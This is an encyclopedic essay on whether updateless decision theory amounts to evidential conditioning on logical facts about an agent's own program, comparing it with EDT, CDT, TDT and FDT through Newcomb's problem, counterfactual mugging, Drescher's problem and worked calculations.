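# Whether updateless decision theory is evidential conditioning on logical facts

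## What the original theory computes, and what it leaves open

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for an agent that is a computer program and knows its own source code. The computer engineer Wei Dai set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. As in most decision theories, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if the agent picks that option. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what that "if" means. Dai's proposal gave the argument a new form, because a UDT agent supposes that a mathematical statement is true, that its own program returns a certain output, rather than that it performs some physical act. It then works out how the world goes under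 that supposition. Dai left this step to an unspecified component, and people still disagree about whether that component is ordinary conditional probability, which would make UDT a form of the older evidential decision theory.

### Two ways of supposing an act

The older argument grew out of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that the agent would take both.

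Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Conditional on taking one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Conditional on taking both, it is there with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, and nothing the agent does now affects whether the million is there. If r is the agent's probability that it is, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000r and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000r + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever r is.

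The formulas differ in a single place. Write A for an act, K for a state of the world and V for value. Then, in slightly different letters from those of Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, they are:

EDT: EU(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) V(A, K)

CDT: EU(A) = Σ_K P_A(K) V(A, K)

P(K | A) is the conditional probability, the probability of A and K together divided by the probability of A. P_A comes from imaging, which, roughly, takes the probability on each world where the agent does not do A and moves it to the closest worlds where the agent does, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. So if the agent is certain that K is causally independent of the act, P_A(K) is just P(K). Fusco illustrates the difference between conditioning and imaging with a Rolex. Learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but acquiring one makes you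 poorer. Instead of imaging, some causal decision theorists intervene on a causal graph. They set the act by hand and cut the arrows leading into it, so that the act is not evidence about its own causes.

Both theories fit a general pattern that Blackwell (2023) defines in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*. A rule of supposition is any function that takes the agent's probabilities and a proposition and returns new probabilities that assign zero to worlds where the proposition is false. Using conditioning as the rule yields EDT, and using imaging or intervening yields versions of CDT.

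English has a similar distinction. If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, somebody else did, but if Shakespeare hadn't written it, probably nobody would have. In *Subjunctive conditional probability*, Schwarz (2018) uses this example to distinguish "indicative" from "subjunctive" supposition, and finds that conditional probability models the indicative kind well. For the subjunctive kind, Schwarz describes three rival accounts, including imaging. So anyone who denies that a supposition is conditioning still has to explain what it is instead.

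### The 2009 design

Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and observations. It must return an output string, Y. Saying "Run S" doesn't explain how it should choose Y, because the designer is trying to find out what S should be.

To compare Y with another output Z, the algorithm works out what would follow if S returned each of them on input X. If S returns Y, any program that calls S on X gets Y back, and one can trace the effect through the rest of that program's run. Other consequences are less direct. A separate program S′ might always give the same output as S without containing a copy of it, give only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on some inputs and not on others. What S returns then limits what S′ returns, and so affects every program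 that calls S′. Dai calls these logical consequences. The theory uses them to account for predictors, since a predictor is a program whose result depends on S in some such way.

The theory also models the physical universe as a program, called a world program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent does not know which program its universe is, so the designer gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3, .... Running each one produces an execution history, which is a complete record of the run. The utility function assigns a number to every combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, with one history per world program. If the agent cares about each world independently of the others, this number can be a weighted sum, and the weights serve as prior probabilities.

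When the agent receives an input X, it considers each output Y it could return. Supposing that S returns Y on X, it forms a probability distribution over the combinations of histories and uses it to average their utilities. It then returns the Y with the highest average. The distributions come from what Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that somehow produces beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. Dai also calls the use of expected utility here a placeholder until someone works out the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

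McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts this version, which Dai later labelled UDT1, into exact notation. Let E stand for a whole sequence ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. The mathematical intuition module is a function M(X, Y, E): the probability that every world program Pi would have the history Ei if the algorithm were to return Y on receiving X. For each X and Y these probabilities add up to one:

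Σ_E M(X, Y, E) = 1

The expected utility of an output is

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

and the agent returns whichever Y makes EU_X(Y) largest.

McAllister's verbal gloss is in the subjunctive ("would be", "were to return"), but nothing in the formulas corresponds to it. They require only that M be non-negative and sum to one, which is weaker even than Blackwell's conditions. The definition allows M to put some probability on a history in which S plainly receives X and returns something other than Y. No sensible module would do that, but the module has to prevent it, because the rule for choosing does not. McAllister observes in a footnote that M need not even have full access to the code of the world programs, since Dai never explained how the intuition works.

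A UDT1 agent uses the input X only to specify which statement it is supposing, "S on input X returns Y". It is called "updateless" because it leaves the weights of the worlds unchanged, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would use X to discard the worlds that do not fit it and then rescale the probabilities of the rest.

Often this difference doesn't change what the agent chooses. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Somebody draws all ten, one after another, and before each draw the agent announces a probability of red and earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. Each possible order of the balls is a separate world. Suppose the first ball was red. The worlds where it was white never call S with the input "red". Provided nothing else in those worlds depends on what S returns for that input, their scores are the same whatever it returns. They add the same constant to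 every option's score, so they don't affect the comparison. The next ball is red in four ninths of the remaining worlds, so the announcement with the best average score is 4/9, which is also the probability Bayes' theorem gives.

### A worked case

Updatelessness starts to matter when a world that the observations exclude depends on the agent's choice anyway. Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, constructed a case of this kind. Omega, a superhuman predictor who never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed differently. The coin has landed, and Omega is asking for the money. Before the toss, being disposed to pay was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Now paying just costs $100. LessWrong's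 reference page on UDT points out that both EDT and CDT agents refuse at this stage, although they would have agreed to the deal if Omega had offered it early enough. (The page assumes that the agents give no weight to being the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction.)

Dai wrote the case as a short program in which Omega asks for money on heads, the reverse of Nesov's version. The agent's balance starts at 100. In the heads world, the program calls S("heads") and subtracts 100 if the result is "give $100". In the tails world, it uses a function named Omega_Predict to forecast what S would do on "heads", rather than calling S("heads") directly, and adds 10,000 if the forecast is payment. The utility of a pair of histories is the average of the final balances in the two worlds.

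Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment on the supposition that S pays, and q the probability that Omega predicts payment on the supposition that S refuses. Both numbers come from M. There are four pairs of histories to consider:

| S on "heads" | Omega's forecast | Heads balance | Tails balance | U(E) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays | pays | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 | p |
| pays | refuses | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 − p |
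| refuses | pays | 100 | 10,100 | 5,100 | q |
| refuses | refuses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 − q |

Paying therefore has an expected utility of 5,050p + 50(1 − p), which is 50 + 5,000p. Refusing has 5,100q + 100(1 − q), which is 100 + 5,000q. The agent pays when 5,000(p − q) is more than 50, that is, when

p − q > 0.01

With a perfect predictor, p is 1 and q is 0, so paying has an expected value of 5,050 and refusing has 100. The difference of 4,950 matches Nesov's figure. Paying is still better when Omega is barely more accurate than chance. If p is 0.51 and q is 0.49, the values are 2,600 for paying and 2,550 for refusing. An agent that had first updated on heads would look only at the heads column, see 0 for paying and 100 for refusing, and refuse.

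UDT1 reaches this answer while choosing one output for one input. It makes no plan for tails, and Dai's program doesn't require it to act there. The answer requires only that the tails world keep its weight of one half and that Omega's forecast there depend on S("heads"). Being updateless is therefore separate from choosing a whole input-output map, which is what Dai's 2010 revision, UDT1.1, does. The two are easy to confuse because later summaries, including LessWrong's page, define UDT as choosing the best policy according to the agent's prior beliefs.

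Dai's solution also assumes that M assigns a sufficiently higher probability to a forecast of payment if S pays than if it doesn't. This is hard to deny if Omega_Predict runs a copy of S, since the copy and the original provably agree. But if Omega relies on cruder signs, such as the past behavior of programs from the same designer, p − q depends on whether M treats the output of S as evidence about those signs. A module that held the signs fixed while varying the output would set p equal to q, and the agent would keep its $100. The rule for choosing is the same in both cases, so the disagreement is entirely about M.

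### Why the agent has to be unsure of its own output

Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to results, and can think through any press. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this player with an agent that is part of the world it is reasoning about. The act such an agent takes is a single fact about the world. In Dai's theory it is also a mathematical fact. S is a definite program and X a definite string, so S(X) has one value, just as 7 × 8 does. If the program in fact pays, then "S refuses on input X" is false in the same way as "7 × 8 = 54". The agent must still suppose that statement true to find out that refusing is the worse option.

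An agent that already knew all of mathematics could not do this by conditioning. It would give "S refuses on X" a probability of zero, and the formula for conditional probability would then divide zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant show. Textbook imaging also fails, because there is no closest world in which a mathematical falsehood is true. On Robert Stalnaker's analysis of subjunctive conditionals, which early causal decision theorists adopted, every conditional with a mathematically false antecedent is true. "If S refused, Omega would pay" and "if S refused, Omega would not pay" are then both true, so the agent cannot use them to choose.

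Real agents do not know all of mathematics. Even with the full source code, an agent can be unsure what S returns on X until it has finished computing. This is called logical uncertainty, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer whose algorithm you know but whose output you don't. You might not know the input, because it came from a coin toss you did not see, in which case thinking cannot settle the output. Or you might know everything about the set-up but not have done the calculation, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which you could settle by thinking alone. The agent is uncertain in this second way about both S(X) and the world programs. Once the coin or the order of the balls is part of the program, each program has one correct history, and an agent that can read the code is unsure of that history only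 because it has not run the program.

Standard probability theory does not allow such doubts, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Every true mathematical statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π, and of its own output, as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues partly solve this problem with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what a program returns on a given input, and revises them as proofs come in. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

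Garrabrant and colleagues ask that a good reasoner have conditional probabilities over such sentences that roughly obey Bayes' theorem. An agent that has not yet settled whether S returns Y on X can therefore meaningfully assign a probability to an execution history given that it does. This gives some support to an evidential reading of UDT, but it does not show that M is this conditional probability. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, whereas an agent facing Omega has to decide now.

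In a 2009 reply to a comment under the post, Dai wrote that the proposal "has huge gaps that need to be filled" and admitted having little idea how to handle logical uncertainty systematically.

### The question about M

Suppose some method gives the agent probabilities P over mathematical statements before it has worked out S(X). On the evidential reading, M needs only P, which the agent conditions on "S(X) = Y" to get the probability of each E. This is logical conditioning, and UDT1 would be EDT with a mathematical statement instead of the act, and with no updating on X. The main alternative is a logical counterfactual, which uses some other rule to determine what would have happened if the program had returned Y. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, does this by intervening on the output in a causal graph.

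The algebra alone cannot decide between them. Fix an input X and take any M whatever. Give each output a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one, multiply M(X, Y, E) by the weight of Y, and the products form a joint distribution that yields M by conditioning. So for a single input one can write every M as a conditional probability of something. The evidential reading has content only if the distribution is the agent's own: the same P that expresses how likely the agent thinks it is that S returns Y, and how likely it thinks each history is. The question is whether, for every output Y to which P gives some probability,

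M(X, Y, E) = P(E | S(X) = Y) = P(E and S(X) = Y) / P(S(X) = Y)

or whether M comes from some other way of supposing that S returns Y on X.

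## The view that the theory is evidential

Dai said in 2019 that the supposition is conditioning, in the comments under *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, a survey by the LessWrong user riceissa (2019). The subject came up through a question about credit, when a commenter reposted an email from Nate Soares, who wrote the 2017 paper on FDT with Yudkowsky. The email explained why the paper did not call its theory UDT and why he and Yudkowsky seldom cite Dai. As Soares remembered it, Dai did not endorse the paper's focus on reasoning with causal graphs and was holding out for a method based on "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". Soares thought this was also one reason Dai had declined to be a co-author. Soares had tried to make the paper's formalism general enough to allow Dai's method, but the two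 disagreed, and the paper emphasized causal graphs instead.

The commenter, Chris Leong, then asked Dai for reasons. Dai replied that conditioning seemed simpler and more elegant, and that Dai knew of no compelling argument for the causal-graph approach. Dai granted that the evidential version has unresolved problems and was happy for others to explore the causal one. Dai also had a historical reason, having specified UDT as conditioning from the start. Putting Dai's name on a paper with a causal emphasis would have made people wonder what had changed.

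Leong also asked why UDT needs logical uncertainty, since Newcomb's problem and similar cases don't seem to require it. Dai answered that the theory needs it to define what conditioning on an action means. If an agent conditions on "I make this decision", the theory has to specify what "I" refers to. One could make "I" a basic element of the agent's picture of the world, but Dai thought this led to all kinds of problems. Dai instead used a logical statement of the form "source code X outputs action/policy Y", where X is the program (S in the notation used here). An agent can condition on such a statement only while it is unsure whether the statement is true.

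Dai had said the same thing in an earlier thread, so the account given ten years after the design is less likely to be a tidied-up memory. In that thread, another commenter proposed assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and then choosing the action with the highest expected utility under the conditional probabilities they imply. Dai replied that the first UDT post had done exactly that, and pointed to the paragraph that sets out the design of S and its expected-utility formula.

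The survey itself classifies UDT1 differently. Riceissa sorts theories by whether they use causal, conditional or logical counterfactuals, and puts EDT under "conditional" and UDT1 under "logical", on the grounds that UDT1 uses the mathematical intuition module. This takes for granted that the module does something other than conditioning, which Dai denies. Abram Demski suggested in the comments that there are really two separate choices here, which one can lay out as a grid:

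| | Suppose a fact about the physical act | Suppose a fact about a program's output |
|---|---|---|
| By conditioning | EDT | UDT, on Dai's account |
| By intervening | CDT | FDT, as the 2017 paper presents it |

A theory can therefore be both logical and evidential. Scott Garrabrant adds a further choice, whether the theory is updateless, in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021). This is a conversation between researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked on FDT, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Rob Bensinger, who published it, says there that the FDT paper was meant to leave open whether one conditions or uses counterfactuals. On that description, Dai's evidential UDT would be a kind of FDT, even though Dai did not want to be involved in the paper.

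### The formula beside ordinary EDT

If M(X, Y, E) is the conditional probability P(E | S(X) = Y), then UDT1 rates an output by

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E P(E | S(X) = Y) U(E)

Ordinary EDT, in the form riceissa gives, rates an act by

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | OBS = x, ACT = a) U(o)

where o is an outcome, OBS is what the agent has observed and ACT is what it does. Both formulas average utilities using conditional probabilities. The important difference is in what comes after the bar.

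"ACT = a" describes a physical event, such as a robot's arm handing over $100, while "S(X) = Y" describes what a program returns. Either can be true without the other, since S might return "pay" while the arm jams, or return "refuse" while a power surge makes the arm hand over the money anyway. A program's output also isn't tied to a place or time. If S returns "pay" on a given input, every machine that runs S correctly on that input gets "pay", and so does a predictor that works through the code.

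The UDT1 formula drops the term "OBS = x" but keeps the input X inside the statement about S. "S returns 'pay' on input 'heads'" can be true even if the coin landed tails, just as "this alarm rings when there is smoke" can be true in a house with no smoke. So an updateless theory can rely on conditioning without contradiction. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026) separates the rule an agent uses to suppose that it takes an option from the rule it uses to learn from what it observes. On Dai's account, a UDT1 agent conditions when it supposes an output, but it does not condition on what it has observed.

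The prior enters the UDT1 formula through the utilities. If U(E) is a weighted sum, with a weight wᵢ for each world and a utility uᵢ(Eᵢ) for its history, then the expected utility becomes

EU_X(Y) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_{Eᵢ} P(Eᵢ | S(X) = Y) uᵢ(Eᵢ)

Here P represents only the agent's uncertainty about how each program runs, and the weights do not depend on the input or output being considered. In ordinary EDT, the corresponding weight is the probability of a world given OBS = x and ACT = a, so it can depend on both the observation and the act.

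Copies need no special treatment. Suppose S plays a prisoner's dilemma against another program, T. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent has proved that T always returns what S returns, then the probability that T cooperates given that S cooperates is 1, and likewise for defecting, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, since P(B | A) is 1 whenever the agent gives A nonzero probability and is certain that A implies B. The same reasoning applies to a program that returns only the first bit of S's output.

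Less reliable predictors work in the same way. Take Omega again, and suppose that before deciding the agent assigns these probabilities to the four combinations of its own output and Omega's forecast:

| | Omega forecasts payment | Omega forecasts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| S pays | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| S refuses | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The probability of a forecast of payment is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 given that S pays, and 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 given that S refuses. The difference is 0.8, far above the 0.01 at which paying becomes worthwhile. If each of the four combinations had a probability of 0.25, both conditional probabilities would be 0.5 and the agent would refuse.

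FDT, by contrast, assumes a graph of what depends on the output of the agent's decision function, and how to draw such a graph in general is an open problem. Dai's claim of simplicity is strongest here, because conditioning uses only probabilities, which the agent needs anyway. But those probabilities have to be right. An agent that filled in the second table with four equal numbers would break no rule of probability theory but would lose the $10,000.

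Ordinary EDT also recommends cooperating with copies of oneself, because the actions of two machines running the same program are correlated. LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, says that UDT evaluates consequences as EDT does, and suggests that the appeal of such cooperation may have contributed to Dai's choice of a more EDT-like formulation.

### What the 2009 wording supports

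Dai's original post says that the agent forms a distribution P_Y for each output Y. The subscript shows that the distribution depends on Y but not how, and the post does not call M a conditional probability.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* comes closest to the evidential reading in its discussion of Omega, where it assumes that choosing to give the money "makes it more likely" that Omega_Predict returns a forecast of payment. M therefore handles degrees of likelihood, and an output can matter to a forecast even if the agent cannot deduce one from the other. This fits conditioning well and is awkward for any reading on which only provable consequences count. But it doesn't rule out a logical counterfactual, since a module that evaluated counterfactual outputs of S could also give a forecast of payment a probability of 0.9 if S pays and 0.1 if it refuses. The verb "makes" even sounds causal,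 although Omega may have finished its forecast long before the agent chose.

Other parts of the post sound less like conditioning. To find what Dai calls the computational consequences of an output, the agent traces how the rest of a program's run would differ if its call to S returned Y instead of Z. A programmer would do this by replacing the call with a fixed value and running the program, which is closer to an intervention. Dai's examples of logical consequences all involve exact relationships, such as a program that always agrees with S. Dai writes that the choice of output for S "must" affect anything that calls such a program, which sounds like deduction.

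These passages don't conflict with the evidential reading either. If a program's history depends only on what S returns, replacing the call to S, deducing its result and conditioning on its output all lead to the same history. The three methods can give different answers when the agent believes that two programs tend to agree but cannot prove it, and the post contains no worked example of such a case. In the comments, Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a belief that two players tend to choose alike counts as logical dependence.

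Dai later told Yudkowsky that the post had not explicitly discussed parts of the universe that are merely correlated with the agent, but that UDT was meant to handle them naturally. This favors conditioning, which picks up correlations automatically. But in the same reply, Dai guessed that M was the same thing as an algorithm for general logical consequences that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory required. That theory, a forerunner of FDT, uses causal graphs, which puts it on the other side of the dispute.

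People in that discussion also used probabilistic language loosely. In a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky described the purpose of timeless decision theory as determining the "conditional probability" that another agent cooperates, given that one's own algorithm does. Since Yudkowsky used that phrase while proposing a causal-graph approach, Dai's "makes it more likely" is weak evidence about what Dai had in mind. Dai's later statements support the evidential reading much more than the original text does.

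### Source code or brain states

To condition on "S(X) = Y", an agent must be able to specify S. A program can contain a copy of its own code, but people have no access to theirs. Dai has acknowledged that this is a reason for not knowing how to apply the theory to humans, and has said that the problem casts some suspicion on the whole idea of treating an agent as an algorithm.

If people were given a probability distribution over the programs they could be, they would have to condition on "the program that I am returns Y". This would bring back the "I" that Dai introduced the logical statement to remove.

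Anthony DiGiovanni, who doubts that agents should think of themselves as algorithms, proposed an evidential theory that doesn't refer to source code. The agent asks what to expect given that its brain goes through the process it calls "deciding to do X" and given everything else it knows, including its reasoning so far. The theory recommends cooperating with an exact copy, because the copy's brain would go through the same process. DiGiovanni therefore argues that the intuition in favor of cooperating with copies is not a reason for agents to think of themselves as algorithms.

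Dai preferred algorithms because they make the theory at least potentially well defined. An AI that knows S can define the consequences of a choice as the logical consequences of a statement about S. Dai could not see how to define them physically, because even a superintelligence could not know every detail of itself as a physical system. DiGiovanni replied that it doesn't need to, since "decision" may be a vague concept and agents with limited powers of reasoning can still use it.

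Another commenter defended algorithms as the more general choice, since programs can simulate physics, which makes a physical description a special case. DiGiovanni objected that people use the idea to support much stronger claims. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, for example, both boxes are transparent, and the agent can see the million before it chooses. Those who recommend leaving the extra $1,000 rely on the claim that it makes sense to regard yourself as an algorithm, and not only as the particular body looking at the boxes.

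The dispute is about what an evidential theory should condition on, so it doesn't support counterfactuals. FDT also has to identify the function whose output it varies, and people know no more about that function than about their source code. The choice of proposition does affect how easily the theory can be updateless. "My brain decides to pay after seeing heads" is true only if the coin lands heads, so conditioning on it eliminates the tails world, whereas "S returns 'pay' on input 'heads'" is compatible with both worlds. To get the same result from physical facts, an agent would have to condition on something like a disposition to pay, which its brain has whichever way the coin lands.

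### Looking for a case where the theories disagree

Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld proposed a theory of roughly this kind. It conditions on a whole policy in the ordinary Bayesian way, using prior probabilities, whereas UDT conditions on a logical fact. Another commenter asked Treutlein for a problem on which their version of EDT clearly conflicts with UDT. He replied that, leaving aside problems that involve updatelessness, he had found no formally specified problem on which EDT and UDT diverge. He was not sure whether the proposal worked or whether it was identical to UDT.

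The exchange took place in a discussion of a problem that the philosopher Arif Ahmed published in 2014. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition on it, which is that the world's earlier condition causes you to choose Bet 2 today. You can take either of two bets on it:

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Someone who holds the past fixed will prefer Bet 1, which is $9 better whether the proposition is true or false. But if you take Bet 2, the proposition is true and you win $1, and if you take Bet 1, it is false and you lose $1. EDT therefore takes Bet 2, and so does UDT on the evidential reading. In a deterministic world program, any history in which S returns "Bet 2" has earlier states that led to that output. This holds whether the proposition concerns yesterday or the birth of the universe.

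A better candidate for a disagreement is the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. A lesion causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers have the lesion. An EDT agent with only these figures values smoking at 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining at −20, so it abstains, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer.

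To pose the same problem for UDT1, one has to write it as programs. Suppose there are two world programs of equal weight, one with the lesion and one without, and S runs on the same input in both. Smoking is then worth half of −90 plus half of 10, or −40, and abstaining is worth half of −100, or −50, so UDT1 smokes. Writing the problem as programs has changed it, however, so this only seems to be the disagreement that Treutlein could not find. S makes the same choice in both worlds, so that choice carries no information about the lesion. An EDT agent that knew this would give the lesion a probability of one half whether or not it smoked, and would get the same −40 and −50.

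If the lesion changed the agent's input, for example by producing an urge to smoke, it could again be correlated with smoking. But the agent would know about the urge before choosing, and once it took the urge into account, its choice would give it no further evidence about the lesion. Philosophers call this the tickle defense of EDT. If instead the lesion replaced S with another program, an agent that knew it was running S would know that it did not have the lesion. Treutlein's words "formally specified" are important because an agent with a full specification knows how its choice comes about, which tends to remove the misleading correlations that separate EDT from its rivals.

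In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case in which FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. Nick Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion, but Demski answered that even EDT and CDT do the same thing there. Demski thought that separating evidential from causal theories requires Troll Bridge, a puzzle about an agent reasoning with proofs about its own actions. In Newcomb's problem, Demski thought, EDT learns to take one box if the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does, but learns to take both if the predictor's forecasts are no better than the agent's own. In the second case, the agent's self-knowledge makes the forecasts uninformative.

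Treutlein's failure to find a counterexample supports the claim that an updateless EDT agent would usually make the same choices as UDT. It is much weaker evidence that M is a conditional probability, because if causal and evidential theories also agree on most well-specified problems, those choices would fit either a causal or an evidential reading of M.

In the exchange, Garrabrant held that EDT is philosophically correct in the way that Bayesianism is, and that CDT is an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. He partly believed that an ideal reasoner should use an updateless EDT that conditions on facts about its algorithm, which is the theory Dai describes. He said the evidential and causal versions disagree only if the agent forms beliefs in some strange, non-Bayesian way. But every real agent does this. Garrabrant thought that an agent that naively treated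 itself as an ideal reasoner could cause a catastrophe, and that CDT is closer to having a structure that can still get the right answer from beliefs formed this way.

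## The view that the theory needs counterfactuals

Yudkowsky thought in 2009 that the module M could not just condition on an output, because an output is also evidence about the reasons behind it. If an agent supposes that its program returns a bad option and treats this as evidence, it may conclude that the option is good. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to suppose the output while holding the reasons behind it fixed, which requires a counterfactual.

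### Drescher's problem

The example that started the argument came from Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*. Yudkowsky (2009) quotes it in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* from a comment Drescher left on LessWrong. An agent draws inferences from some facts it knows about the world and itself, then picks the action that implies the facts it likes best. Suppose it has seven actions, A1 to A7, and action Ai is worth i.

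The agent considers A7 first and correctly values it at 7. Then it supposes that it chooses A6, which is worth 6. It knows that it maximizes utility and that an action worth 7 is available, so it infers that A6 must be worth at least 7, or it would not have chosen it.

Each step follows from what the agent believes, but four statements cannot all be true: the agent maximizes utility, A7 is worth 7, A6 is worth 6, and the agent chooses A6. Anyone who supposes the last has to give up one of the others, and a rule of supposition has to determine which. An agent that is certain of the other three cannot condition on choosing A6, because it gives that choice a probability of zero. If it has slight doubts about them, conditioning makes it give up whichever it doubts most. An agent that trusts its own rationality more than its reading of the price list will conclude, conditional on choosing A6,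 that it misread the price of A6.

Yudkowsky thought the agent goes wrong by treating a supposition as news. If you had brief amnesia and someone trustworthy told you that you had chosen A6, you should conclude that you had calculated a higher expected utility for it. An agent comparing its options has received no such news. Yudkowsky compared this with the Kennedy assassination. If you learned that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, you would conclude that somebody else did. But if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then on the usual view of the causes nobody else would have. This is the same contrast as in the *Hamlet* example, and Yudkowsky held that a decision calls for the second kind of "if". He warned that an agent using the first kind could conclude that hypothetically deciding to cross a road makes the road safe.

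### Cutting the output off from its reasons

Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory (TDT) gets the second kind of "if" from causal graphs, using a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl helped develop. As in the versions of CDT that use such graphs, the agent sets one variable by hand and recomputes everything downstream, while everything upstream keeps its old probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this surgery, and the TDT agent picks its action by the rule

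argmax_A Σ_O U(O) P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

Here O is an outcome, and the arrow □→ stands for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". The agent directly sets the output of its own decision computation. Its comparison of A6 with A7 lies upstream of that output, so setting the output to A6 leaves the value of A6 at 6, and the agent chooses A7.

Causal graphs usually contain physical events, so Yudkowsky had to explain why one should include a mathematical fact. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you have inspected both and know their exact physical state. By the standard rules for causal graphs, once you know all the common causes of two events, learning about one should not change what you expect of the other. But if you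 haven't done the multiplication yourself and you learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will expect 56,088 on Venus too. To follow the rules, the graph needs another node for the unknown product, with arrows to both displays. A predictor who runs a copy of the agent's code is like the second calculator. The prediction is downstream of the agent's output, so TDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

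TDT still uses conditioning. The agent first conditions on the known starting state of its computation, including its own utility function, to account for anything its makeup reveals about the outside world. It then performs surgery on the computation's output. Yudkowsky also thought the surgery might be necessary to stop an infinite regress, since the formula has to model its own output to choose it.

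Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake, but drew a weaker conclusion from the example. He had meant it to show that an agent needs some rule for what to hold fixed, and he pointed out that different rules give different kinds of counterfactual. His 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* makes the same point about the "would be-if" relation on which choice depends. Pearl and the philosopher David Lewis had each defined such a relation, and Drescher doubted that either definition was necessarily right for making choices. He also described the theory in *Good and Real* as something like a modified evidentialist one. So Drescher, who came up with the problem, did not think it ruled out every evidential theory.

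### Dai's two answers

Yudkowsky described UDT as a fixed weighting of possible universes, each with a causal graph, in which the agent sets its logical output by surgery. Dai replied in the comments that the causal graph "doesn't sound like UDT1" and showed how UDT1 would solve Drescher's problem without one. The world program calls the agent's program, S, with the input "the value of action Ai is simply i", takes the action that S returns, and converts it into utility. For each action, S works out the utility at the end of the run assuming that S returns that action, then picks the action with the highest utility.

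Dai answered Drescher's worry about A6 by saying that S "is simply not programmed to think that". S would simulate the world program with the instruction "return A6" in place of itself, and get a utility of 6. Dai added in a further edit that this assumes the mathematical intuition module works that way.

If M does work that way, it is not conditioning. Replacing S with "return A6" is surgery on a program instead of on a causal graph. M gives probability 1 to the history in which the action is A6 and the utility is 6, and the agent doesn't need to assign a probability to S returning A6. The method would work even if the agent were certain that S returns A7, in which case the probability conditional on S returning A6 is undefined.

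Substitution alone, however, is too narrow for Dai's own theory, because it affects only the places where a world program calls S. In Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging, the tails world calls Omega_Predict instead. If that function forecasts S's output by analyzing its code without running it, replacing calls to S changes nothing in the tails world. Omega's forecast is then the same whether S pays or refuses, so the agent keeps its $100. To get the answer Dai wanted, M needs another rule for programs that depend on S without calling it.

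Yudkowsky pressed this point in his next comment, arguing that an agent has to know that its output is connected with the contents of a box, or with what the driver does in Parfit's hitchhiker. (In that problem, a driver finds you dying in the desert and takes you to the city only if the driver expects you to pay on arrival.) Yudkowsky thought causal graphs would supply these connections.

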